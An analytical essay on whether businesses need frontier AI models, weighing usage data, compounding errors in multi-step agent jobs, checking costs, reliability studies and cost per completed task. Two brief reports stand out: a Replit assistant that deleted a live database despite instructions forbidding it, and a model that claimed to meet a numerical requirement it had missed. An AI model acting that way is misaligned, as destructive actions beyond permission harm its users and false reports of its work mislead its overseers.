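Demirer and colleagues inferred that, for many uses, the gains from a frontier model don't seem to justify its higher price. Their data fit this well, since most of OpenRouter's customers chose something cheaper than the best model even though switching to it would have taken very little effort.

But the capability customers bought also rose quickly. The median score was 30 in January 2025 and 44 by the end of the year, nearly twice GPT-4's 24. Demirer and colleagues emphasized this rise more in the 2026 version, writing that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall" (quoted in asator's German-language newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). The average price per token stayed fairly stable, which suggests that customers used falling prices to get better models rather than to reduce their bills.

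Many customers did not keep the savings from cheap models. This suggests that either those models didn't yet meet most customers' needs in January 2025 or customers found harder work for models to do.

The rise doesn't prove that customers need better models. A new model often replaces an old one at the same price, so customers may switch without needing the improvement. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as its predecessor, for instance, use of the older model fell by about as much as use of the newer one rose. The mix of work may also have changed. If programming grew as a share of tokens, the median would rise even if no customer upgraded.

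Both readings can be partly right. Customers used models well below the frontier throughout the year, but the models they chose became more capable as the frontier advanced. For a typical OpenRouter customer, then, a new top model seems to have mattered mainly because a similarly capable one would soon be affordable.

### When the user doesn't see the bill

Bradlow, by contrast, told Gerut he doubted that most large companies even think about using different models for different parts of their work. He said they probably use their most sophisticated model for everything.

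The Azure data support half of that. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage on one. But a firm's most-used model was not necessarily the most capable one available.

Bradlow may be closer to the truth about employees with seats, who don't pay for each token. Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations and API requests from February, when Opus was its most capable class of model. Paying users of its chat product chose Opus for 51% of their use, even though the default was the mid-tier Sonnet. Similarly, one of Accenture's systems started every new session with a mid-tier model, and a large share of its employees switched to the most powerful one.

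Accenture treats this as a source of waste, and it may be, because employees who spend none of their own money have little reason to choose a cheaper model. But employees can also judge the answers they get, and some may have switched because the mid-tier model's answers weren't good enough. We can't tell which reason they had from the switch alone.

Anthropic's data show that users match the model to the work to some extent. Anthropic estimated each task's value from the hourly wage of the workers who usually do it. For every extra $10 an hour, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in the chat product and by 2.8 points on the metered API. This fits the upgrade rule, since mistakes on well-paid work probably cost more. But the effect is small. The Opus share is 6 points higher for a $60-an-hour task than for a $20-an-hour task in chat, and about 11 points higher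 on the API. Anthropic sells these models and has some interest in reporting that customers choose Opus for valuable work.

### Usage in 2026

More recent figures come from companies and investors, who define the frontier in different ways. Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, repeated the OpenRouter exercise for the most popular models there. He counted a model as near the frontier if it scored within 10% of that week's best model on the list. Between early November 2025 and late May 2026, these models' share of tokens fell from about 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. In one week in August, the average token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored about 23% below the best available anywhere.

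The frontier share is much higher at Ramp, a platform that American companies use to manage their spending. Frontier models accounted for about 53% of usage in early August 2026 and 45% by September, according to Fortune (2026). Ara Khazarian, Ramp's chief economist, called the new data a "crack in the AI thesis" because cheaper tokens had not produced a rush for the best models. The eight-point fall is large, but it covers only about a month, and new releases keep changing which models count as frontier.

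Ramp's 45% is four to seven times the Wharton–Accenture estimate, but they can both be right, because Ramp measures usage, the framework counts tasks, and hard tasks tend to be long. Suppose that 8% of tasks need a frontier model and each uses ten times as many tokens as a routine one. Frontier models would then process about 47% of all tokens even if companies used them only for the tasks that need them. The factor of ten is invented, but an agent that rereads its files at every step can easily use that many more tokens than a model that sorts an email. Some companies are probably still using frontier models for far more work than they need to.

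Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many laboratories' models, so it benefits when they use several. In July 2026, Vercel found that open-weight models processed 36% of the gateway's tokens but received about 9% of the money. Tokens from the other models therefore cost nearly six times as much on average, yet customers still used those models for 64% of their tokens.

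Back-office agents do much of the work that sceptics consider routine. In May 2026 Anthropic received between 70% and 80% of what Vercel's customers spent on these agents, and a similar share for coding agents, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). Anthropic's high prices inflate that share, and an unknown part of the money went to its cheaper models, Sonnet and Haiku. Between mid-August and mid-November, 15.8% of the teams on the gateway used Sonnet 5.5, 15.4% used Haiku 5.5 and 9.6% used Opus 5.5, according to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026). No version of Fable was among the six most widely used models. Many of these teams seem to think that Anthropic's models are worth paying extra for, but that its best one usually isn't.

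## Reliability and the value of the last few percentage points

Most of the evidence so far concerns single answers or requests. An agent that handles a refund or closes the month's accounts has to get many steps right in a row, so a model that looks good enough on each step can still fail at most of these jobs. This is probably the most serious objection to the premise that mid-tier models already reach the quality ceiling.

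### How errors add up over a job

Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For a job of 20 steps, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
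| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model that gets 99% of single steps right completes the whole job more than twice as often as one that gets 95% right. A buyer who compares them only on single steps might decide that the difference isn't worth paying for. The last few points also add more than the earlier ones. Moving from 94% to 95% per step raises the job's success rate by 7 percentage points, while moving from 98% to 99% raises it by 15. On long jobs, better models can therefore bring increasing returns for a while.

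The upgrade rule still works, but *p* has to be the success rate for the whole job. Suppose a 20-step job is worth $10 when it succeeds and loses $40 when it fails. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% is worth about $4.30 a job. A buyer who mistook that half-point gain per step for a half-point gain on the whole job would value it at 25 cents.

Economists call this O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to machines in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and output is the quality levels of all the tasks multiplied together. If the firm rents a machine to do a task at a fixed quality, the worker has more time for the remaining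 tasks and does them better.

Because of this "focus" effect, even a mediocre machine can raise output. If a job has five tasks and a machine takes over one, the model's formula implies that output rises as long as the machine's quality is at least 41% of what the worker used to achieve. If the machine takes over four, it needs 67%. Improvements also multiply across tasks, so a machine that is 5% better raises output by 5% when it does one task and by 22% when it does four. A better AI model is therefore worth more to firms that automate more of the job.

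In the model, a worker who spends twice as long on a task does it twice as well. That is optimistic for most office work, so the direction of these effects is more believable than the percentages. Gans and Goldfarb both disclose consulting work and stakes in start-ups, though this matters less for a mathematical model than it would for a survey.

### Errors that aren't independent

The 20-step calculation can underestimate the success rate, because agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. A programming agent can run a set of tests, see that one fails and try again. If a model gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and the job's rate rises from 36% to 82%. A firm may be able to get this improvement by adding checks to the harness, without changing the model.

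Errors can also share a cause. An agent that misreads the refund policy may get every refund in a batch wrong. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a job succeed or fail together, a 95% success rate per step means 95% of jobs succeed. The success rate for many real jobs is probably between 36% and 95%.

In the grading study by Mertens and colleagues, success rates fell only a little as tasks got longer. If a task ten times as long had ten times as many independent steps, a model that managed 80% of the short tasks would manage only 11% of the long ones, but their results imply about 73%. This suggests that simply multiplying success rates is a poor guide to some office work. However, the study graded written answers, and a report can be usable despite a weak paragraph, while a payment to the wrong account is harder to overlook.

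### What checking costs

A firm can put up with an unreliable agent if someone can check its work quickly. Let *V* be the time needed to check a result and *H* the time a person would need to do the job from scratch. The person always spends *V*, and when the agent has failed, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the person also has to do the job. The expected time is

*V* + (1 − *p*) × *H*.

This is less than *H*, the time without an agent, whenever *p* is greater than *V*/*H*.

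Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, gave an example of this rule in September 2026, according to Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*. If a job takes a person an hour and checking takes six minutes, an agent that succeeds more than 10% of the time could begin to create value. McKinsey advises companies on using agents, and 10% is only the break-even point, at which the firm has saved no time and still has to pay for the tokens. The savings come at higher success rates:

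| Agent's success rate | Expected human time per job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 36 minutes |
| 80% | 18 minutes |
| 97% | 7.8 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 minutes |

Raising a model's accuracy from 50% to 80% saves 18 minutes a job, while raising it from 97% to 99% saves just over one minute. Each percentage point saves the same 36 seconds, but near the top there are few points left to gain, and checking takes up nearly all the remaining time. This is good evidence for the sceptics' view. If a firm checks everything anyway and its current model is right 97% of the time, a better one can't save it much time.

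The rule assumes that the checker notices every error, which is optimistic. It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't help the person who takes over, but it often does.

The person could also send a failed job back to the agent instead of doing it by hand. If each attempt independently has the same chance of success, the expected time falls to *V*/*p*, which is 12 minutes at a 50% success rate and 7.5 minutes at 80%. The better model now saves 4.5 minutes instead of 18. Retrying helps much less when the model makes the same mistake every time.

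*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models chains of steps with retries. An AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, so a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one. In one example, the AI's success rates on three consecutive steps are 95%, 30% and 90%. Like the 20-step calculation, the model treats errors as independent, so an attempt at all three steps works only about 26% of the time. Handing over the whole chain still takes less of the worker's time. It takes 15.6 units, including retries, compared with 35.4 if the worker does the first two steps and the AI only the third. The difference arises because checking the chain's result takes just 4 units, while the first step alone takes a person 25.

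A low success rate over a whole job therefore doesn't rule out a cheap model if someone can check the result cheaply and the firm can wait for retries.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues also show that the gains from a better model can arrive in jumps. Suppose two consecutive steps each take a person 8 minutes to do and 6 minutes to check (the times come from another of their examples). If a new model raises the AI's success rate on each step from 50% to 60%, the firm should still do both by hand, which takes 16 minutes. At 70%, it should give both steps to the AI and check only the second, which takes about 12 minutes. A firm that tried the 60% model might reasonably decide that upgrades don't matter to it, even though the next one would save it time.

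They found some signs of this pattern in data on real work. AI tends to do runs of neighbouring steps rather than scattered ones, and the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI when the steps around it do too. The data show which steps people give to AI, but not how much time this saves.

### When nobody checks

The six minutes of checking disappear only if the firm stops checking. Errors then reach the customer or the ledger. If putting one right costs *D* minutes of staff time, counting refunds and lost business as time, the expected cost per job is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Leaving the work unchecked is cheaper than checking it when

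*p* > 1 − *V* / (*D* − *H*).

If the hour-long job still takes six minutes to check and an uncaught error loses the firm 660 minutes (11 hours), the threshold is a 99% success rate. At that rate, the firm spends an average of 6.6 minutes per job whether it checks or not. At 99.9%, a firm that still checks every job spends 6.06 minutes, while one that has stopped checking spends only 0.66. The improvement of 0.9 percentage points saves the first firm about half a minute per job and the second almost six.

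A small gain in reliability can be nearly worthless to one firm and remove nine tenths of the remaining cost for another. A firm will not see this saving if its staff still check every result while it measures the benefit of an upgrade.

The more damage an error can do, the higher the success rate a firm needs before it can stop checking. If an uncaught error loses the firm about 100 hours, that rate is 99.9%. Rare disasters also count towards the average loss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A firm that could suffer a loss like that might do better to restrict what the agent can access than to wait for a more reliable model.

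The firm also has to check a lot of its agent's work to know how reliable the agent is. If 3,000 results in a row are correct, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. An accounts office with 100,000 invoices a year can gather that evidence in a couple of weeks, but a legal department with 200 contracts a year would need 15 years and would change models many times before then. The last few percentage points of reliability are therefore easiest to use on frequent work whose results can be checked against a standard, which is the kind of work sceptics expect to benefit least from better models.

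Some firms could limit their checks to results that the agent flags as uncertain, but this depends on whether the agent can detect its own mistakes.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents can do this, and whether they have become more dependable as their average accuracy has risen. They ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability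 of 20%.

They measured consistency separately from accuracy. If a model succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*s* − 1)². The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. They then averaged consistency with robustness, which is how well performance holds up when wording and conditions change, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

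Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

A model that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score, so some of the smaller models' consistency may just be repeated failure. Although consistency has improved slowly, agents are more accurate than they were in 2024, and the time a firm saves by using an agent and checking its work depends mainly on accuracy.

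Consistency matters more when a firm decides how to handle a model's failures. If the model always fails on the same kind of booking, the firm can send those bookings to a person. If it fails at random, retries can help, but the firm can't predict which customers will get a wrong answer.

The findings on confidence are discouraging for firms that hope to check only the work a model is unsure about. Recent models, Claude in particular, have become better at estimating their overall success rate. On τ-bench, however, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating correct results from incorrect ones, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence did separate the two to some extent, but this has not improved noticeably.

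Robustness was uneven too. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but several did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On the airline tasks, the most recent models broke fewer rules, such as those on verifying a customer's identity, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them very small, with a single harness for each. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, which may be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a capable enough model would automatically be reliable. They agree that a model that never made mistakes would be, but say current agents are far from that. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably might be useful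 as an assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.

METR's measurements suggest more progress. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measuring length by the time a person would need. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the tasks, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that their length has still grown exponentially. Even so, 80% is far below the 99% at which the firm in the example could stop checking.

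### Longer jobs in practice

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers hand to agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, the company estimated how many of these tasks the agents completed without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
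|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If each longer task were two of the shorter ones in a row, with independent errors, the agents would have completed about 5% of the longer tasks in March and 21% in October. They did considerably better, perhaps because they recovered from some mistakes or because researchers delegated only the long tasks that suited the agents.

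At these success rates, improvements still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes. The expected human time falls from 159 minutes at the March rate to 117 at the October rate. Because the agent still fails more than half the time, people spend far longer redoing failed tasks than checking its work.

A better model may not explain all of the improvement. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI also benefits from showing that its agents are improving, though some of its figures are unflattering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Fortune reported that, according to OpenAI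 in September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

The checking rule leaves out the cost of running the agent, which is negligible for an invoice but not for this work. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Few businesses would spend that much on an employee's AI use, so OpenAI's experience is better evidence of what agents can do on long jobs than of what a typical firm should buy.

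METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a cleaner comparison of an older model with a newer one because it assigned people to models at random. Each participant had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A better model can therefore be worth a good deal even when a person stays involved throughout. But this was a single technical task with no obvious quality ceiling, since a program can nearly always be made faster.

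Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, makes a related objection to small models in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*. Weinbach accepts that models such as Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 can handle light work, but says they tend to fail at more demanding jobs, such as writing a whole program from a plain-language description, even with a harness. Weinbach adds that running a model six times to get one correct response may cost almost nothing, but that almost every user will pay $20 a month to nearly guarantee a correct one the first time.

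The argument for paying for a correct first response is persuasive when a person has to check each attempt. Checking six attempts at six minutes each takes 36 minutes, which costs $24 at a wage of $40 an hour, more than the month's subscription. The argument is much weaker when software can do the checking, as it can for many programming tasks.

Weinbach gives no test results for the claim that small models break down, and the other evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, better calibrated and safer, which supports Weinbach's claim, but that smaller ones were often at least as consistent. They didn't test Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6. Raffel cites reports that small open-weight models with a good harness are nearly as useful for coding as the frontier models of late 2025, which counts against Weinbach's claim.

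A model that is "nearly as useful" can still fail much more often on long jobs. If errors go uncaught, a small model that gets 98% of steps right fails on about 33 of every 100 twenty-step jobs, compared with 18 for a frontier model that gets 99% right. The difference would hardly show on a short job whose output someone will read anyway, such as the parking-ticket appeal that Azhar cites in the same article as not needing a brilliant model.

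## Cost per completed task and the use of cheaper models

The good-enough argument also relies on the top model costing more. Its list price per token is clearly higher, but the cost of processing an invoice also depends on how many tokens the model uses, how often it has to start again and how long someone spends checking the result. A fairer measure is the cost per completed task, which is the total spending on a batch of tasks, including retries and human checking, divided by the number of acceptable results.

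### Why the price per token misleads

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science, programming and open-ended chat, and added up each model's cost. The list price here is the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

| Model | List price | Total cost of the nine sets |
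|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 |

Opus had twice the list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro but cost about a third less to use. Across 252 comparisons, covering every pair of models on every set of questions, the model with the lower list price cost more 21.8% of the time. A revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* added agent tasks and reported a figure of 32%.

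Reasoning tokens cause most of these reversals. On one lottery problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the right answer by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost two and a half times as much, although its tokens were far cheaper. When Chen and colleagues excluded reasoning tokens from the costs, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

The three least expensive models to run in the table were all small ones. Opus cost 21 times as much to run as Haiku, though its list price was only five times as high, so a buyer who relied on list prices would have underestimated the saving from choosing Haiku. Chen and colleagues also compared total cost rather than cost per correct answer, and they set the models to reason as fully as they could, which a firm coding invoices doesn't need.

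Open-weight models tend to use more tokens than closed models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. If an open-weight model costs 90% less per token, using four times as many tokens reduces the saving per task to 60%, and using ten times as many eliminates it.

A model's effort setting also changes its cost per task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting. The average cost was 27 cents at the low setting and $1.24 at the second highest, so the extra reasoning added cost but wasn't needed to solve those tasks. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost. On the tasks it always solved in one benchmark, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls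 without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at the low setting, and cost more than four times as much.

### What agents spend

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each, using the same harness. The agents used 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question.

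Most of the tokens were input tokens, since agents reread so much at every step. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though cached text has the lowest price per token.

The cost of running the same model on the same problem can also vary widely. In the extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another, but on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. According to Estrada, Lari Hämäläinen of McKinsey also gave the 30-fold figure when warning executives about agents, but it is a poor guide to an ordinary month's bill.

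Spending more on a run didn't reliably improve accuracy, which rose a little between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest problems. It was also slow to stop when it couldn't solve a problem. On the 100 problems that every model failed, it used about 2 million more tokens than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. A firm pays for failed attempts too, so a model that fails often can be expensive even if its successful attempts cost little.

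Budgeting for agents is hard because their token use is difficult to predict. Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use before starting. The estimates were nearly always too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take were only a rough guide to token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average for problems they expected to take over an hour. The experiment covers only programming, and the models date from around 2025, but the rereading that drives the cost is common to most agents.

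### When the more expensive model is cheaper

The earlier calculation for retries counted only the time spent on checking. If each attempt also costs *c* in tokens, and *k* is the cost of checking it, the expected cost per completed task at a success rate of *p* is

(*c* + *k*) / *p*.

In a hypothetical example, a cheap model costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, while a top model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time.

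| | Cheap model | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks each attempt for free | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| A person checks each attempt, at $4 a time | $8.20 | $6.25 |

A $4 check is six minutes of a person's time at $40 an hour. With that check included, the model with ten times the token cost is about a quarter cheaper per completed task. The two models cost the same when a check costs $1.40, or about two minutes of the person's time.

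So the premise that the top model costs more is most likely to hold for work that software can check, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order. It is much less likely to hold for contract review, where a lawyer has to read every attempt. It also becomes more likely to hold as the cheap model improves. If the cheap model succeeded 80% of the time and the top one 90%, the cheap one would cost less per completed task in both rows of the table, at 13 cents against $1.11 in one and $5.13 against $5.56 in the other.

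Sellers have noticed that customers dislike paying for failures. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like large customers to pay only for completed work rather than for tokens, according to Fortune. OpenAI would then pay for retries, but customers would still have to check what counts as complete.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Demirer and colleagues found in usage data that most developers use models below the frontier. They also found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at release, so a fall of that size would bring the price down to about 3 cents.

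Across 152 models in December 2025, each additional point on the Intelligence Index was associated with a 3.9% higher price. That compounds to a price about 47% higher for ten points and slightly more than twice as high for twenty. But the score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in price. Whether a model was open-weight mattered far more, since open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than other models with the same score.

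Yet the average price customers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, as they moved to better models. They also used many more tokens, so their bills did not fall.

Some commentators explain the rise in AI spending despite falling token prices with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The headline of *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents the extra spending as a result of the lower prices. Whether that is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. A price cut leaves total spending unchanged if the elasticity is −1 and increases it if the elasticity is more negative than −1.

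Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a provider that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and take in about 1% more money. They read this as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. The estimate barely passes the −1 threshold for a Jevons effect, and its margin of error easily includes −1. It also comes from comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so many of the extra tokens would come from customers leaving a rival host. OpenRouter's software would cause some of this switching, because it can choose the host itself and takes price into account. The response of the whole market must therefore be smaller.

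A larger effect is possible over several years, as firms find more uses for AI. Eric Bradlow of Wharton told Gerut that a task from a year ago is cheaper today, but "I'm asking it to do 100 different things" that he wasn't asking for then. If the cost of a task fell by 90% while the number of tasks grew a hundredfold, the bill would be ten times as large.

Hämäläinen puts more emphasis on how much work each task involves. Agents inspect and rewrite whole codebases that a human programmer would barely touch, so a job takes far more tokens than it used to. He adds that AI vendors are keeping part of the efficiency gains as higher profit margins. According to a news analysis on Euronext, the cost of completing a task is rising, partly because AI companies are replacing flat subscriptions with usage-based charges. This needn't contradict Bradlow, since the cost of an old task can fall while firms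 give AI bigger ones.

A rising bill is therefore weak evidence that a firm is using a better model than it needs. Switching to a cheaper model would lower the price of each call, but, as State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) points out, it would not reduce the number of calls. For example, an agent that opens the same file twenty times would still do so if each call were cheaper.

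### Routing and cascades

A firm that wants top quality on hard tasks and low prices on easy ones can use several models. In routing, software looks at each request and sends it to the cheapest model that it expects to cope. A cascade doesn't have to guess in advance:

1. A small model attempts the task.
2. A check accepts or rejects the result. It might be a set of software tests, a comparison with the ledger or a second model's opinion.
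3. If the check rejects the result, a large model does the task.

The firm pays for the small model and the check every time, but for the large model only on the share of tasks, *e*, that the check sends on. The average cost is

*c*(small) + check + *e* × *c*(large).

If the small model costs 1 cent per task, the check half a cent and the large model 10 cents, and the check sends 10% of tasks on to the large model, the average cost is 2.5 cents per task, compared with 10 cents for using the large model for everything. The cascade remains cheaper until the check sends on 85% of tasks, so it can save money even if the check sends on many tasks unnecessarily.

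The main risk is failures that the check misses. The cascade in the example saves 7.5 cents a task, or $7.50 per hundred. If it lets through two more wrong results per hundred than the large model would have produced, the saving disappears once each mistake costs $3.75. For the invoices described earlier, where a mistake cost $6 including the lost value of a good result, the cascade would lose money if it let through more than 1.25 extra errors per hundred. A firm can easily overlook this because the saving appears on the AI bill and the errors appear elsewhere.

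*FrugalGPT*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who also worked on the price-reversal study, set out the idea of a cascade. The models it tested are now obsolete, so the savings it measured are a poor guide to what a cascade would save today.

In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested a similar method with eight models on four benchmarks. They used the same model for both attempts, starting at its lowest reasoning effort and retrying at its highest only after a failed check. Compared with using the highest effort throughout, the median cost saving was 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on graduate-level science and 15.5% on a set of software problems. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, all eight models solved more tasks this way, four at lower cost and four at higher cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate there rose from 83.0% to 88.6%,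 while its cost fell by 17.4%.

A business should expect smaller gains than the study found, because the benchmark's own grader checked the answers and let no wrong ones through. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that many real deployments have no such check. Part of the rise in success on the agent tasks probably comes from a second try, which the models fixed at the highest effort didn't get. Most of the team work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models and benefits when customers look beyond the biggest laboratories, though open-weight models did not do especially well on Terminal-Bench.

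The same experiment gives little support for routing tasks in advance. When Sun and colleagues let a model choose its own effort level from the task description, it did no better overall than choosing at random. Models also weren't reliable judges of their finished work. In one case, Sol passed at low effort, but at its highest effort it reported meeting a numerical requirement that the grader found it had missed.

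Firms can avoid part of this problem because they know where a request comes from. An accounts office can send every invoice to a small model without using software to assess how hard each one is. Making a cheaper model the default is simpler still. A development manager at an American software company with about 2,000 employees told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that doing so had cut costs by 30%. The manager didn't say whether the quality of work had changed.

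Cascades are also less suited to long agent runs than the formula suggests. Different models can't share a cache, so a large model that takes over partway through has to read the whole history at the full input price. If the small model has made bad changes to the files, the large one may also have to fix them.

### The turn to cheaper models in 2026

For about two years, many companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of progress, a habit the industry called "tokenmaxxing". By late May 2026, some were reconsidering. Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said there was no proven link yet between heavy AI use and useful results, according to Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026). Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code,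 Anthropic's programming agent, partly because of the cost. It also cites a consultant whose client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude.

The half-billion-dollar bill is an outlier, but ordinary bills were also rising fast. Someone who works with large companies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the companies' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month.

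CNBC reported in July that companies were choosing the cheapest adequate model. According to The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest model* (2026), which relayed the report, AI bills had tripled despite the collapse in token prices, and some companies had capped what employees could spend. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said token prices might need to fall by as much as 90% for widespread adoption.

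The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 July that companies large and small were turning to lower-priced models, some of them Chinese. In many cases they kept using models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well, according to the article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI*. Mike Saeks of Cursor, which makes programming software, compared using the most powerful models for mundane tasks to driving a Lamborghini to buy milk.

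One of the Journal's examples was Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to lawyers. Harvey gives everyday work to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model equipped with a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, GLM-5.2 calls Anthropic's Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Journal's report. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, said the company was trying several such arrangements to cut costs sharply while keeping or improving performance.

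This is a cascade in which the small model assesses its own work, so its success depends on GLM correctly identifying the tasks it can't handle. Rabanser and colleagues found that, in customer service, most models' confidence predicted their errors no better than chance. They didn't test GLM-5.2, and Harvey may well have better checks for legal work. Still, a missed clause can go unnoticed for years. The commentary doesn't report what share of tasks reach Fable or how many hard ones GLM wrongly keeps, and those two figures would determine whether the arrangement saves money. It does show that a company can need a frontier model and use it for only part of its work.

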